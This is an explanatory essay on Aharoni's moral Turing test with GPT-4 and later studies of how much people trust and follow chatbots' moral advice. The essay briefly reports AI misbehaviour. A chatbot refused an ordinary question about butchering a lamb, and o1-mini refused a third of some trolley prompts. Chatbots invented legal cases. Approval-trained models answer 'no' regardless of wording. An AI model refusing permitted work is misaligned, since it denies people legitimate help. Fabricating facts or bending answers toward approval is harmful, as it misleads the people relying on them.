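# Eyal Aharoni's warnings about uncritical reliance on AI moral advice

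## The warning and the experiment behind it

Eyal Aharoni, a psychologist at Georgia State University in Atlanta, has warned since 2024 that people may take moral guidance from AI systems without checking whether it is any good. His warning is about language models, which learn from large amounts of text and write answers to questions. He tested one of them, OpenAI's GPT-4. The warning first appeared at the end of *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), a journal article he wrote with eight co-authors. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues wrote that if people regard these systems as more virtuous and more trustworthy, they "might uncritically accept and act upon questionable advice".

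That sentence combines a finding with a forecast. American adults who didn't know who had written what rated GPT-4's moral explanations above those of university students. The forecast is that people with such opinions will act on bad advice. IEAI's *Pandora's Bots?* (2025), an account of a talk Aharoni gave in June 2025 published by an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, repeats the sentence word for word.

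Aharoni studies moral decision-making and the psychology of law, and his profile at The Conversation lists the deterrence of antisocial behaviour and the influence of emotion on legal decisions among his subjects. He told Dolan (2024), in *AI-generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers, study finds*, that his laboratory thought moral reasoning must be "still uniquely human" if any capacity was. People were already consulting chatbots on moral questions, he said, and he wanted to know whether they would trust the answers.

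### A Turing test for morals

The experiment derives from a test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. Turing thought the question "can machines think?" was too vague to answer, so he replaced it with a game. A judge exchanges written messages with a hidden human and a hidden machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell which is which. Brookings' *Do AI systems have moral status?* mentions that researchers have since announced that a language model passed this ordinary version.

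In 2000 Colin Allen, Gary Varner and J. Zinser, in *Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent*, proposed a version of the Turing test in which the judge may ask only moral questions. If the judge cannot tell a machine's answers from a person's, the machine counts as morally intelligent, at least on some definitions. They also offered a variant meant to cover conduct as well as conversation. Thomas and Hussain (2023) explain in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test* that the judge in this variant reads paired descriptions of morally significant actions, one performed by a human and one by a machine, and tries to pick out the machine.

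Both versions are flawed because a machine can fail by being too good. If its answers are always a little more thoughtful than a person's, the judge soon learns to spot them. Allen and his co-authors therefore suggested a comparative Moral Turing Test, in which the judge decides which set of responses is more moral instead of guessing which came from the machine. The machine passes if it does at least as well as the human.

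Thomas and Hussain object that such tests don't measure morality, because a machine can pass by correctly attributing right and wrong without acting rightly. A person, similarly, can say that helping others is good and never help anyone. Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, had already called the test insufficient for evaluating an autonomous system. They preferred verification, in which the system is built so that its decisions rest on explicit norms that people can inspect. Bohn defended the test in *The Moral Turing Test*, and the argument has continued in philosophy journals.

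The objection counts against anyone who concludes that GPT-4 is a moral agent because it passed the test, a conclusion Aharoni and colleagues themselves doubted. It matters less for Aharoni's warning, which is about how people receive moral talk, because the test covers such talk.

### Ten transgressions, two answers each

The researchers called their procedure a *modified* Moral Turing Test because, unlike in Turing's game, participants read finished passages instead of asking questions, and nobody instructed GPT-4 to pass as human. The researchers wanted conditions close to ordinary use, where a person types one question into a chatbot and reads one reply.

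They began with ten short scenarios, each describing a transgression. Five were moral, including a robbery at gunpoint, a punch thrown at a pizza delivery boy and the shooting of a dog. The other five were conventional, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, eating with one's fingers in a restaurant or, for a man, wearing a skirt to the office.

The usual way to draw this distinction is to ask whether the act would still be wrong if somebody in authority allowed it. Levy (2013), in *Psychopaths and blame*, recounts that children as young as three can do this. They accept that talking in class is fine if the teacher permits it, but deny that the teacher's permission would make it fine to hit someone. Psychologists have added two more marks of a moral rule, that breaking it is especially serious and that people justify it by pointing to the welfare of victims. Levy argues that these marks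 don't always occur together. A pinch hurts its victim but is probably a lesser wrong than parking across a freeway ramp at rush hour, and boxers waive their right not to be punched.

In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012), Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl asked 109 incarcerated offenders to sort transgressions into moral and conventional ones, having told them that half were of each kind. Offenders high in psychopathy did about as well as the others. Levy replied that the task tested whether people know how others use moral words, which an anthropologist can know about a culture without sharing its morals. This objection does little to weaken the 2024 experiment, where the distinction served only to vary the scenarios, but it does make any difference between the two kinds harder to interpret.

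The researchers collected the human answers by asking 68 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course to explain in a few sentences why each act was or was not wrong. Two trained raters then picked the best answer to each scenario. An answer had to be at least 150 characters long and give at least one moral reason, and the raters also scored how much they agreed with it and how good they thought it was.

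The researchers asked GPT-4 the same question but kept its first answer each time, without any such selection. They capped its answers at 600 characters because its earlier attempts had run far longer than the students'. They also corrected grammar in both sets of answers and deleted phrases like "in my opinion", which had opened nearly all of GPT-4's answers. GPT-4's passages were still about a quarter longer, averaging 405 characters against the students' 324. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply in the same journal, attributes the ratings to writing style.

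In the robbery scenario, for example, participants read about a man who wants money for drugs, follows a passer-by into an alley and holds him at gunpoint. The student wrote that this is wrong because the robber hurt an innocent man, who would be badly affected whether or not the gun went off. The student added that the robber had bad intentions from the start and was taking a hard-working person's money to feed an addiction. GPT-4 wrote that the robber's use of force and intimidation violates the victim's right to safety and personal autonomy, and that his plan to spend the money on drugs makes the act worse by prolonging a cycle of addiction and harm.

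The verdict is the same in both. Somebody who "agreed more" with GPT-4 here was not siding with it on a moral question, since the two passages do not differ on one. That person preferred its reasons, or the way it put them. (The student also seems to have made up the detail that the victim was hard-working.)

The researchers surveyed adults recruited through the website Prolific to match the US population in age, gender and ethnicity. Of the 363 who consented, 299 finished, which is the sample size given in the abstract. The analysis excludes 13 of them who failed a check on attention or comprehension, leaving 286.

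Participants saw the two responses in each pair side by side, without labels, and answered ten questions about them, including which response they agreed with more and which responder was more virtuous. They could answer "no preference" to any question. The researchers waited until participants had finished all ten pairs to reveal that a computer had written one response in each. Participants then went through the pairs again and tried to identify the computer's response.

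### A consistent preference, by a modest margin

Each participant's score on a quality is the number of times they chose the student minus the number of times they chose GPT-4. Scores can range from −10 (GPT-4 every time) to +10 (the student every time), and "no preference" counts as zero. The averages were as follows.

| Quality | Mean score | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent | −2.96 | Yes, for GPT-4 |
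| Rational | −2.40 | Yes, for GPT-4 |
| Agreement | −2.10 | Yes, for GPT-4 |
| Trustworthy | −1.54 | Yes, for GPT-4 |
| Virtuous | −1.17 | Yes, for GPT-4 |
| Fair | −1.12 | Yes, for GPT-4 |
| Better person | −1.08 | Yes, for GPT-4 |
| Emotional | −0.34 | No |
| Biased | −0.21 | No |
| Compassionate | +0.01 | No |

The result for bias had a p-value of 0.046, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05. But the researchers ran ten tests and divided the threshold by ten to reduce the risk of false positives, so the result was not statistically significant. The median participant's average score across all ten qualities was −1.40, which satisfies the comparative Moral Turing Test, as the researchers had predicted when they preregistered the study.

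A score of −2 means that someone chose GPT-4 two more times than the student over ten pairs. They could have agreed more with GPT-4 five times, with the student three times and with neither twice. They could also have split the pairs six to four in GPT-4's favor, or chosen GPT-4 twice and had no preference about the other eight. The averages don't distinguish these patterns, but none of them looks like uncritical reliance on GPT-4. Even on intelligence, the quality on which GPT-4 scored best, the average corresponds to roughly six choices for GPT-4 and three for the student, with one undecided.

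Aharoni and colleagues call the overall effect large (r = −0.64), and by the usual conventions it is. But this r comes from a test that ranks people's scores, so it reflects how consistently they leaned towards GPT-4 and is almost unaffected by how far they leaned. If every participant's score had been a tenth of the size, r would have been the same.

So the preference was widely shared, but its margin was modest. Georgia State University's press release used the word "overwhelmingly", which obscures how small the margin was. Scores also varied a good deal between people. The standard deviation for agreement was 2.83, larger than the mean, so a fair number of participants probably agreed equally with both sides or more with the students.

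GPT-4's lead was bigger on moral transgressions than on conventional ones, with medians of −0.90 and −0.40 on a scale from −5 to +5. (The article prints these as −90 and −40, which are outside that range.) The researchers suggest that GPT-4 may have given more impartial and nuanced justifications when someone had been harmed.

All ten rating questions were about perceived quality, meaning how good the explanation or its author seemed to the reader. None was about accuracy, although IEAI's account of the Munich talk describes participants as judging the passages for "accuracy". A persuasive explanation can score well on all ten and still be unsound.

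The result also depends on whose answers GPT-4 was compared with. The student answers were the best of their batch, which made the comparison harder for GPT-4, but each was only a few sentences long and written by a beginner in philosophy. Aharoni told Dolan that he would like to see chatbots compared with professors. Other researchers have since run a similar test. The Decoder reported on a study by Dillion and colleagues in which 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas, and GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, scored higher than the *New York Times* ethics columnist Kwame Anthony Appiah on almost every measure. Weak human answers are therefore unlikely to fully explain the 2024 result.

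### Spotting the machine

Before the reveal, the researchers asked participants who they thought had written the passages. Of the 286 participants, 153 said undergraduates, and only seven suggested that an AI might be involved. The question listed human groups and an open "some other source" box, but no computer option, because the researchers did not want to plant the idea. Participants with a vague suspicion had to type it in, so seven may be an undercount, though the true number was probably not high.

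Once they knew, participants identified the sources fairly well. The researchers had predicted that they would do no better than chance, but the typical participant picked the right passage in seven out of ten pairs. Participants clearly beat chance on nine of the ten scenarios, with accuracy ranging from 82% for someone trying on a shirt in a store to 59% for the shot dog. On the tenth, in which someone sets a fire, they narrowly missed the corrected threshold for statistical significance.

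In this part, 80.1% of participants were right on more than half of the ten pairs, meaning at least six, compared with about 38% expected by chance. About 71% of all guesses were right. *AI’s moral musings seem more convincing than humans’* (Reynolds, 2024) correctly reports the 80% as a share of people. Dolan treats it as a share of guesses, writing that participants could distinguish the AI responses "in about 80% of cases", which overstates their accuracy.

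Aharoni told Dolan that people recognised the AI "because it was too good". The article more cautiously offers this as one possibility among others. If quality had given GPT-4 away, people should have spotted it most easily on the moral transgressions, where its lead was greatest, but they did slightly worse on those than on the conventional ones. This is only weak evidence against his explanation, because there were just five scenarios of each kind. The participants themselves most often mentioned word choice and length (70% each).

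The result also does not seem to hold everywhere. In *A moral Turing test*, a later experiment with different scenarios, participants often struggled to tell human justifications from AI ones.

### What nobody was asked to do

Participants in the 2024 experiment read judgements of strangers' past actions. They had not sought advice, and the passages contained no recommendations to follow. They also had no decision to make and nothing to lose by trusting the wrong author.

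The researchers also never deliberately showed anyone a bad answer from GPT-4. They used its replies to ten fairly plain questions, several with a verdict that hardly anyone would dispute. Testing whether people accept questionable advice uncritically would require giving them some and seeing whether they notice. In its warning about such advice, the article cites a catalogue of ChatGPT's failures, which is evidence that chatbots make mistakes but not of how people respond to them.

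The ratings were also relative, so participants could choose GPT-4 as the more trustworthy of two authors while trusting neither very much. Because nearly everyone thought both authors were human, the scores measure responses to the text rather than attitudes to AI, as the researchers intended. When the researchers asked about those attitudes at the end of the survey, the average participant was rather unwilling to consult a chatbot on a moral question.

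## Why Aharoni thinks AI moral advice gets more trust than it deserves

High ratings are a problem only if the advice is worse than it seems. Aharoni told Dolan in May 2024 that people "might trust the AIs responses more than they should". His experiment measured people's trust in GPT-4's answers but didn't establish how much of it was deserved. On that question he relied on general arguments about language models. Two of them come from the interview alone, one from the joint paper, and a comparison with psychopaths appears in both.

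### What the models have read

Aharoni said that chatbots know only what is popular on the internet, and so "see the world through a pinhole". This claim about their training data is too strong. Language models also learn from books and other sources, and developers then train them further on what people consider a good answer.

The narrower claim that the training text over-represents some people's morals has better support. Aharoni and colleagues noted that GPT-4's data might over-represent dominant Western political ideologies. The people who wrote the human responses in their experiment were Western too, so it could not have revealed such a bias. Aliah Zewail and her co-authors looked for one directly and found, according to UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Leads New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, that large language models "stereotype the moral values of non-Western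 populations in predictable ways".

Thilo Hagendorff, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, draws the opposite conclusion from the same training data. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, he argues that a person can learn from only so many books and social experiences, whereas a language model "basically knows the Internet". By that comparison, the human adviser has the narrower view. An undergraduate has read far less text than GPT-4 was trained on, and an American undergraduate's perspective is probably no less Western.

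So the pinhole argument does not show that a chatbot's advice is worse than a friend's. It is stronger as an argument about scale, which Aharoni did not make in the interview. Everyone who consults the same model gets advice with the same blind spots, unlike people who each ask a different friend.

### Con artists and bullshit

Aharoni also said that chatbots, being "programmed to always respond", often produce false or misleading information "with the confidence of a savvy con artist". Chatbots do make things up, and lawyers have filed briefs citing cases that a language model invented. But chatbots don't always respond. Later in the same interview, Aharoni said he had told one that he was a moral psychologist and asked for the pros and cons of butchering a lamb for a recipe, and it refused. He blamed the developers' guardrails, which he thought "often overshoot".

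The con artist analogy fits badly because a con artist usually knows that his story is false. In the joint paper, Aharoni and colleagues instead use the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea of "bullshit", which is speech that aims to persuade without regard for whether it is true. They present the claim that language models bullshit as the sceptical view, alongside a more charitable view that the models understand what they write about. They argue that if the models bullshit convincingly about morality, people may accept bad moral explanations from them.

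The experiment did not test that condition, which is hard to test. Checking whether a legal case exists is simple, but few moral questions can be checked so simply. Consistency offers an indirect check. Someone trying to get a moral question right should give the same answer when only the wording changes, while someone indifferent to the truth has no particular reason to.

*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' answers to moral dilemmas were highly sensitive to trivial changes, such as relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". Oh and Demberg concluded that earlier findings about the moral judgements of language models could not be upheld. This sensitivity is a good reason to discount a single confident answer, though it doesn't prove that the models understand nothing, since wording sways people as well.

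### The comparison with psychopaths

Aharoni told Dolan that chatbots are "kind of like a psychopathic personality". He said they seem rational and articulate but "lack the emotional checks and balances that make us moral agents". The joint paper adds that GPT-4 could tell moral transgressions from conventional ones, an ability that Aharoni's 2012 study of offenders suggested criminal psychopaths also have. GPT-4 also scored well on intelligence and rationality but not on emotion or compassion. This reminded Aharoni and his co-authors of the saying that psychopaths "know the words but not the music".

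The ratings only weakly support this. GPT-4 and the undergraduates scored about the same on both qualities, so if its scores are a sign of missing feelings, the undergraduates were missing them too. Later, when participants had to explain their guesses about which passage the computer had written, about 68% of them described its answers at least once as more rational or less emotional. But by then they knew they were looking for a computer, and they may have been describing what they expect computers to be like.

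Even if the models feel nothing, we can conclude less about their advice than the word "psychopath" suggests. People have reason to be wary of a psychopath's advice because he may be using them for his own ends, but a lack of feeling doesn't by itself give a chatbot any ends. Aharoni said in the same interview that chatbots "are not good or evil" and are "just tools". Emotional checks such as guilt also matter most for conduct, because they stop people from doing what they already know is wrong. An adviser doesn't carry out the act, and the person who asked still has feelings. The psychopathic offenders in the 2012 study also did not appear to be ignorant of what other people condemn.

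Some theorists see detachment as an advantage. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* describes their expectation that an artificial adviser will be more consistent and impartial than a person because it has no personal prejudices. Critics reply that moral values depend on context and change with experience and culture, so an adviser cannot simply apply fixed principles everywhere. Oh and Demberg's results also cast doubt on the hope for consistency.

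Emotion might still improve advice by helping an adviser notice things. A friend who winces at a humiliation will probably bring it up, even if the person telling the story passed over it. If this is how feelings help, models should do worst when nobody has picked out the morally important facts for them.

Relying on AI for moral advice may also have a drawback even when the advice is good. People who ask a moral question are often sharing something personal and want closeness more than instruction, according to Scientific American's *Please Don’t Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT*.

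### How much of the rating was style

*Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply published in *Scientific Reports* in November 2025, attributes the 2024 ratings to writing style.

Aharoni and colleagues had already conceded part of this. They knew GPT-4's passages were longer, so they varied the line spacing to make the difference less obvious. They chose not to match the lengths exactly in order to keep the model's ordinary tone. They also admitted that style and content are hard to separate, since readers use word choice to work out what a writer means. They suggested that future researchers could match the lengths more closely or replace the written answers with illustrations.

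The robbery passages show how hard it is to separate better reasoning from better wording. The student wrote of hurting an innocent man, while GPT-4 wrote of violating his "right to safety and personal autonomy". Some readers will think GPT-4 gave a better reason, because its phrase names what makes robbery wrong, and others will think it gave the same reason in more formal words.

Other experiments give the style explanation only partial support. *A moral Turing test* used older models from the GPT-3.5 family. Length, typos and first-person pronouns predicted whether people thought an AI had written a justification, but none of these features was associated with agreement. This is evidence against a simple preference for longer answers, though vocabulary or tone could still have an effect.

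Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, tried to remove the difference in style. They took twenty dilemmas from Appiah's *New York Times* column and gave GPT-4 one of his replies as an example of style. Raters who did not know the source still chose GPT-4's advice over Appiah's 57% of the time. But an answer that imitates a good columnist still has a style, and Christian Terwiesch told Scientific American that the appeal of a model's moral advice is hard to separate from its delivery.

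If style does explain the 2024 ratings, they are no evidence that GPT-4 reasons better than students, but they might strengthen Aharoni's warning. He fears that people will accept bad advice because it sounds good, and readers who rate polished answers more highly will presumably do so even when the advice is bad. In human writing, polish is at least a rough sign of care, because writing well takes effort. A language model can write a mistaken answer as fluently as a correct one, so readers can infer much less from its polish.

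### The case that the advice is good

Hagendorff thinks the moral reasoning of language models is "way better than the moral reasoning of an average human". He accepts that they lack emotion, self-consciousness and intention, but says they still give reasonable answers to ethical problems.

Danica Dillion and her colleagues ran two studies, including the comparison of GPT-4o with Appiah that is the best-known evidence for this view. In the first, people rated a GPT model's moral explanations as more correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than those of ordinary participants, though the differences were small, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. In the second, GPT-4o clearly beat Appiah on every quality except nuance. The researchers concluded that language models had "in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning".

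Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, objects to using crowd workers as judges. He told Scientific American that ethical dilemmas seldom have plainly right answers, and that a crowd worker who reads quickly may have trouble accepting an answer Appiah has thought about for a long time. He thinks it "wrongheaded" to assume that the crowd's average opinion is more reliable than Appiah's.

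This is a fair objection to treating Dillion's ratings as a measure of soundness, and it also applies to the 2024 ratings. But it doesn't show that GPT-4o's advice was bad, and expertise doesn't guarantee good advice. *Please Don’t Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* describes experiments in which people learning a word-search game did no better with tips from top scorers than from low scorers.

Meincke and colleagues partly answered Marcus by recruiting judges with relevant training (13 academics, four pastors and a rabbi). They also asked 69 MBA students and 100 laypeople. The experts chose GPT-4's advice over Appiah's 55.5% of the time, the MBA students 51.3% and the laypeople 59.6%. Only the laypeople's preference was statistically significant. Just 11 experts made this choice, too few to detect a modest preference either way. Still, the experts should have favoured Appiah if GPT-4's answers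 had contained flaws that any trained reader would spot.

The dilemmas were also newer than the model, so GPT-4 could not have been trained on Appiah's answers to them. Meincke and colleagues point out that some of Dillion's dilemmas may have been old enough to be in GPT-4o's training data.

### When the relevant facts are buried

Appiah's correspondents have usually worked out what is troubling them before they write. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues argue in *Discerning What Matters* (2026) that this is often the hard part. They divide moral competence into five skills: noticing which features of a situation matter, weighing them, explaining why they matter, reaching an overall judgement, and recognising what further information would help. Aharoni's ten transgressions, like the scenarios in most such research, test the first skill badly because they contain little except the facts that matter.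 Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and found that evaluations focus mainly on whether the models match human judgements on curated cases.

Kilov and colleagues ran two experiments with the same six models. The first used twelve scenarios from published collections. Twenty-two members of the public answered some of them, and the researchers kept the best human answer to each. Then 590 people chose the better answer in each pair on each of the five skills.

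For the second experiment, the researchers drew twelve new scenarios from an unpublished collection of everyday stories, removed morally loaded language, and left the relevant facts among irrelevant details. They also added answers from professional philosophers, and 586 people judged the answers. The following results compare the answers with the public's on noticing what matters.

| Model | Published scenarios | New scenarios |
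|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Better (+0.33) | No clear difference |
| o1 | Better (+0.24) | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | Better (+0.17) | Worse (−0.14) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Better (+0.14) | Worse (−0.35) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | Worse (−0.21) |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The scores are log-odds, so +0.33 means judges would pick GPT-4o's answer over the human one about 58 times in 100, and −0.35 means they would pick Claude's about 41 times. Both differences are moderate, but they go in opposite directions. No model did significantly worse than the public on any skill in the first experiment. In the second, Claude and Gemini were also worse at weighing the features. The models and the public did about equally well at giving reasons and reaching a judgement.

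The judges were again crowd workers, so Marcus's objection applies here. Anyone who dismisses such ratings when they favour the models should hesitate to rely on these ones. The philosophers' answers, for instance, did no better than the public's, perhaps because philosophers have no special skill with everyday dilemmas, or perhaps because the judges could not recognise that skill.

The two experiments differed in more than whether facts were buried. Most judges in the first experiment lived in North America, while most in the second lived in Britain. GPT-4o, one of the models tested, had rewritten the new scenarios, which may have helped it.

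The models presumably wrote as fluently in the second experiment as in the first, yet most of their advantage disappeared, so the judges cannot have been rewarding fluency alone. Kilov and colleagues do list style as a possible influence, however. Three models did poorly, which fits the idea that an adviser without feelings will overlook things. But the other three did no worse than people, and there is no reason to think they feel more than the first three do.

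Aharoni's complaint that chatbots always respond also looks less damaging here. Four of the models beat the public at identifying missing information in the first experiment, and Gemini did so in the second. However, the researchers explicitly asked for this, which chatbot users usually don't do.

### Doing nothing and saying no

Cheung, Maier and Lieder published better evidence about soundness in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in June 2025. Their study did not depend on anyone's opinion of the answers. They gave 13 moral dilemmas and nine cooperation problems to 285 Americans and four models: GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct. The dilemmas included whether to blow the whistle on unethical practices and whether to allow medically assisted suicide.

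In the cooperation problems, the models were more altruistic than the participants. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that in the moral dilemmas the models favoured inaction much more than the participants did, even when acting might have helped more people. This alone does not make their advice unsound, since many people believe that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. But the models preferred inaction whether or not the action would have broken a moral rule, which weakens that defence.

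In a second study, with 474 new participants, the researchers found a clearer fault. They reworded the dilemmas without changing the options, and the models tended to answer "no" however the question was put. If someone asks whether to report a colleague's fraud, and then whether to keep quiet about it, a model with this bias leans towards "no" both times. The two answers recommend opposite things, which no moral theory can justify. The human participants did not show this bias, and neither did GPT-4o, according to an earlier version of the paper. Both biases appeared again in a third study, which used everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly.

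The last study compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the cause. The version fine-tuned as a chatbot showed both biases strongly. The version that had only learned from text did not, and neither did Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. This is a problem for the pinhole argument, because the fault apparently came from the later training and not from the internet. Maximilian Maier, one of the researchers, told Dolan that the biases arose from efforts to match what "the company and its users considered good behavior for a chatbot".

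Maier's explanation supports Aharoni's conclusion better than Aharoni's own analogies do. If developers train a model to give answers that people like, a high rating shows that the training worked but is much weaker evidence that the advice is sound. Maier similarly concluded that people's ratings of a model's answers are not enough to detect such biases, and he advised people not to "uncritically rely on advice from large language models".

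The models in both research projects date from late 2023 to early 2025, and developers have since replaced them with far more capable ones. Newer models may well be better at picking relevant facts out of a messy story. It is harder to guess whether the biases have gone, because they seem to have come from training for approval, not from a lack of ability.

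## Whether people who rate AI advice highly go on to follow it

Bad advice does harm only when somebody acts on it. Participants in Aharoni's 2024 experiment just compared passages in an online survey, so his warning about uncritical reliance needs support from studies in which people had to make a judgement of their own.

### Rating, trust, influence and deference

Suppose an accountant discovers that a colleague has been padding his expenses and asks a chatbot whether to report him. It says she should and explains why. She may rate the answer highly because she finds it clear and fair. She may trust the chatbot, meaning that she expects its answers to be good before she reads them. The answer may influence her, making her more willing to report him than she would otherwise have been. Or she may defer to the chatbot, reporting him because it told her to, without assessing its reasons.

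Any of these can happen without the others. She can admire the answer and still keep quiet because the colleague is a friend. She might also distrust chatbots but change her mind because of a point in the answer that she had missed, such as that junior staff will get the blame when the accounts don't add up. The chatbot has then influenced her, but she hasn't deferred to it, because she weighed the reason and found it good.

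Deference is often sensible. Most patients take prescribed drugs without being able to assess the pharmacology, and they have reason to trust their doctors, who are trained, have a track record and can lose their licence. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, holds that deference is harmless in itself but does damage when it leaves people with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that don't fit their own values.

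The accountant defers uncritically if she hasn't looked at the reasons and has no grounds for thinking the chatbot reliable on questions like hers. Such grounds are hard to find in ethics, where nobody can look up the right answer afterwards. But she can make some easy checks, such as asking for the case against reporting him or talking to someone who knows the firm. An experiment would demonstrate uncritical acceptance only if it showed that people skip checks like these or follow poor advice as readily as good advice. Most experiments so far have shown only that the advice influences people.

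### Aharoni's two routes to harm

In Georgia State University's press release, Aharoni described two ways people might come to rely on AI for moral guidance. They might interact with a computer without realizing it, or knowingly consult one because they trust it more than they trust other people.

The accountant knows she is typing to a chatbot, so the first possibility concerns moral talk she meets elsewhere, such as a reply on an advice forum. Machine-written text could easily pass as human there. Hardly any of Aharoni's participants suspected a computer before the researchers mentioned one. In *A moral Turing test*, people earned money for every correct guess about who had written a justification, yet they got only 64% right with one model and 71% with another. Accuracy dropped further when the researchers had GPT-3.5 shorten one model's answers and add typos. But not knowing the source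 adds to the danger only if people who do know are more careful, which depends on how an AI label affects them.

The first evidence against the second possibility comes from Aharoni's own survey. At the end, Aharoni and colleagues asked participants how willing they were to consider asking an AI, "such as a highly trained chatbot", for moral advice. The average answer was 2.38 on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"), clearly below the midpoint of 3. The same people had just preferred GPT-4's explanations, though nobody had told them that they had. Opinions varied (the standard deviation was 1.22), so some participants were quite willing. Most had little recent contact with chatbots, and people with more experience might answer differently.

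The psychologists Simon Myers and Jim Everett tested trust directly in four preregistered studies with 2,604 participants. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* reports that people trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones, even when both gave the same advice. They also trusted both kinds of adviser less when the advice was utilitarian, for example when it accepted harm to some people for the greater good. Participants who agreed with an AI adviser's decision still expected to disagree with it more in future than with a human adviser.

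Aharoni was probably wrong about the motive, at least for the average person, but he may still have been right that people would consult AI. A chatbot is cheap, private and available at any hour, so even someone who would trust a friend more might ask it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which nearly half of American adults under 30 had sought relationship advice from AI, and nearly a third of US teenagers said they talked to AI instead of people for "serious conversations".

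### How far advice moves people

Aharoni and colleagues cited one experiment on whether a chatbot's moral advice changes minds. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT, two weeks after its release, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It gave arguments sometimes for the sacrifice and sometimes against it, depending only on the wording or chance. The researchers kept three answers on each side.

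Each participant then read one of these answers and judged one of two dilemmas. In the "switch" dilemma, diverting a runaway trolley kills one person instead of five. In the "bridge" dilemma, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large stranger in front of it. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a moral adviser.

Participants who had read an argument for the sacrifice approved of it more often than those who had read an argument against it, and in the bridge dilemma the advice reversed the majority verdict. Labeling the advice as ChatGPT's made no significant difference. In the bridge dilemma, though, the advice had a somewhat weaker effect under that label (p = 0.054), so participants may have given AI advice slightly less weight.

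Afterwards, 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgement without the advice. If they had been right, the judgements they said they would have made alone should have been similar whichever advice they had read, but these still differed in line with the advice. Only 67% thought that others would have made the same judgement without the advice. Aharoni seems to have made this point in his Munich talk, since IEAI's account opens with the line that "people tend to underestimate how much they are influenced by the AI".

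The experiment has two weaknesses. The researchers recruited 1,851 people but analysed only the 767 who could correctly say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. They had planned this in advance, and it makes sense if the aim is to study the label. But those 767 had paid attention to the advice, so its effect on a typical reader is probably smaller. The experiment also had no group without advice, so it can't show whether both kinds of argument moved people or only one did.

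*What Should (A)I Do?*, Wolff's 2026 doctoral dissertation at the University of Regensburg, fills part of that gap with four studies. In the first, on nine dilemmas about sacrificing people, advice to respect a moral rule made people more likely to do so, but utilitarian advice had little effect, so people weren't simply doing as they were told. The second, on twenty everyday dilemmas, is less reassuring because selfish advice shifted decisions as well as altruistic advice did.

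In the third study, participants saw AI and human advice side by side. When the two conflicted, they relied on the content of the advice and how helpful they found it, and showed no general preference for either source. In the fourth study, which is closest to the case of an accountant who has already half made up her mind, participants made a decision, read advice, and then decided again. They stuck to their first choice much less often when the advice opposed it, and those who found the advice helpful were more likely to switch. AI and human advice had comparable effects throughout.

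That last finding comes closest to directly linking high ratings of advice to following it. It doesn't establish which comes first, since people may also call advice helpful because it changed their minds. Wolff interprets the results as evidence that people use advice as a shortcut, but the results fit equally well with people reading the reasons and finding some persuasive.

In two studies with 1,925 participants, Ikeda (2024), *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, also found that ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions much as an expert's did. It didn't influence every decision, and those based on negative emotions were particularly resistant. People who were more afraid of being wrong were more open to both kinds of advice, but this was unrelated to how much they trusted AI.

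Two of the three researchers behind the ChatGPT experiment have since also become worried that a model with a settled view would push all its users the same way, whereas inconsistent advice pushes them in different directions. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, put each of the two trolley dilemmas to two OpenAI models 1,000 times. GPT-4o recommended pulling the lever in 41.5% of its answers, and o1-mini, a model built to reason before answering, did so in 99.2%. GPT-4o never recommended pushing the man off the bridge, whereas o1-mini did in 40.1% of cases and refused to answer in another third.

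Pfeffer and colleagues fear that people will follow such a model "without much reflection". They tested no users, so this is a forecast, like Aharoni's warning. They also tried only one wording per dilemma. Utilitarian advice is also the kind that Myers and Everett's participants trusted least, and it barely influenced Wolff's participants in dilemmas of this sort.

### Distrusting the label, absorbing the content

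People distrust AI advisers, yet they are about as open to AI advice as to a human's. They can distrust an adviser and still consider its advice, because whether to push the man off the bridge is a question about the man rather than the adviser. When the chatbot tells the accountant that junior staff will get the blame, she can compare this with what she knows of the firm. If it's true, it matters just as much as if her sister had said it. Her distrust of chatbots makes a difference mainly when she has to take the chatbot's word for something, which she has to do less when it gives reasons.

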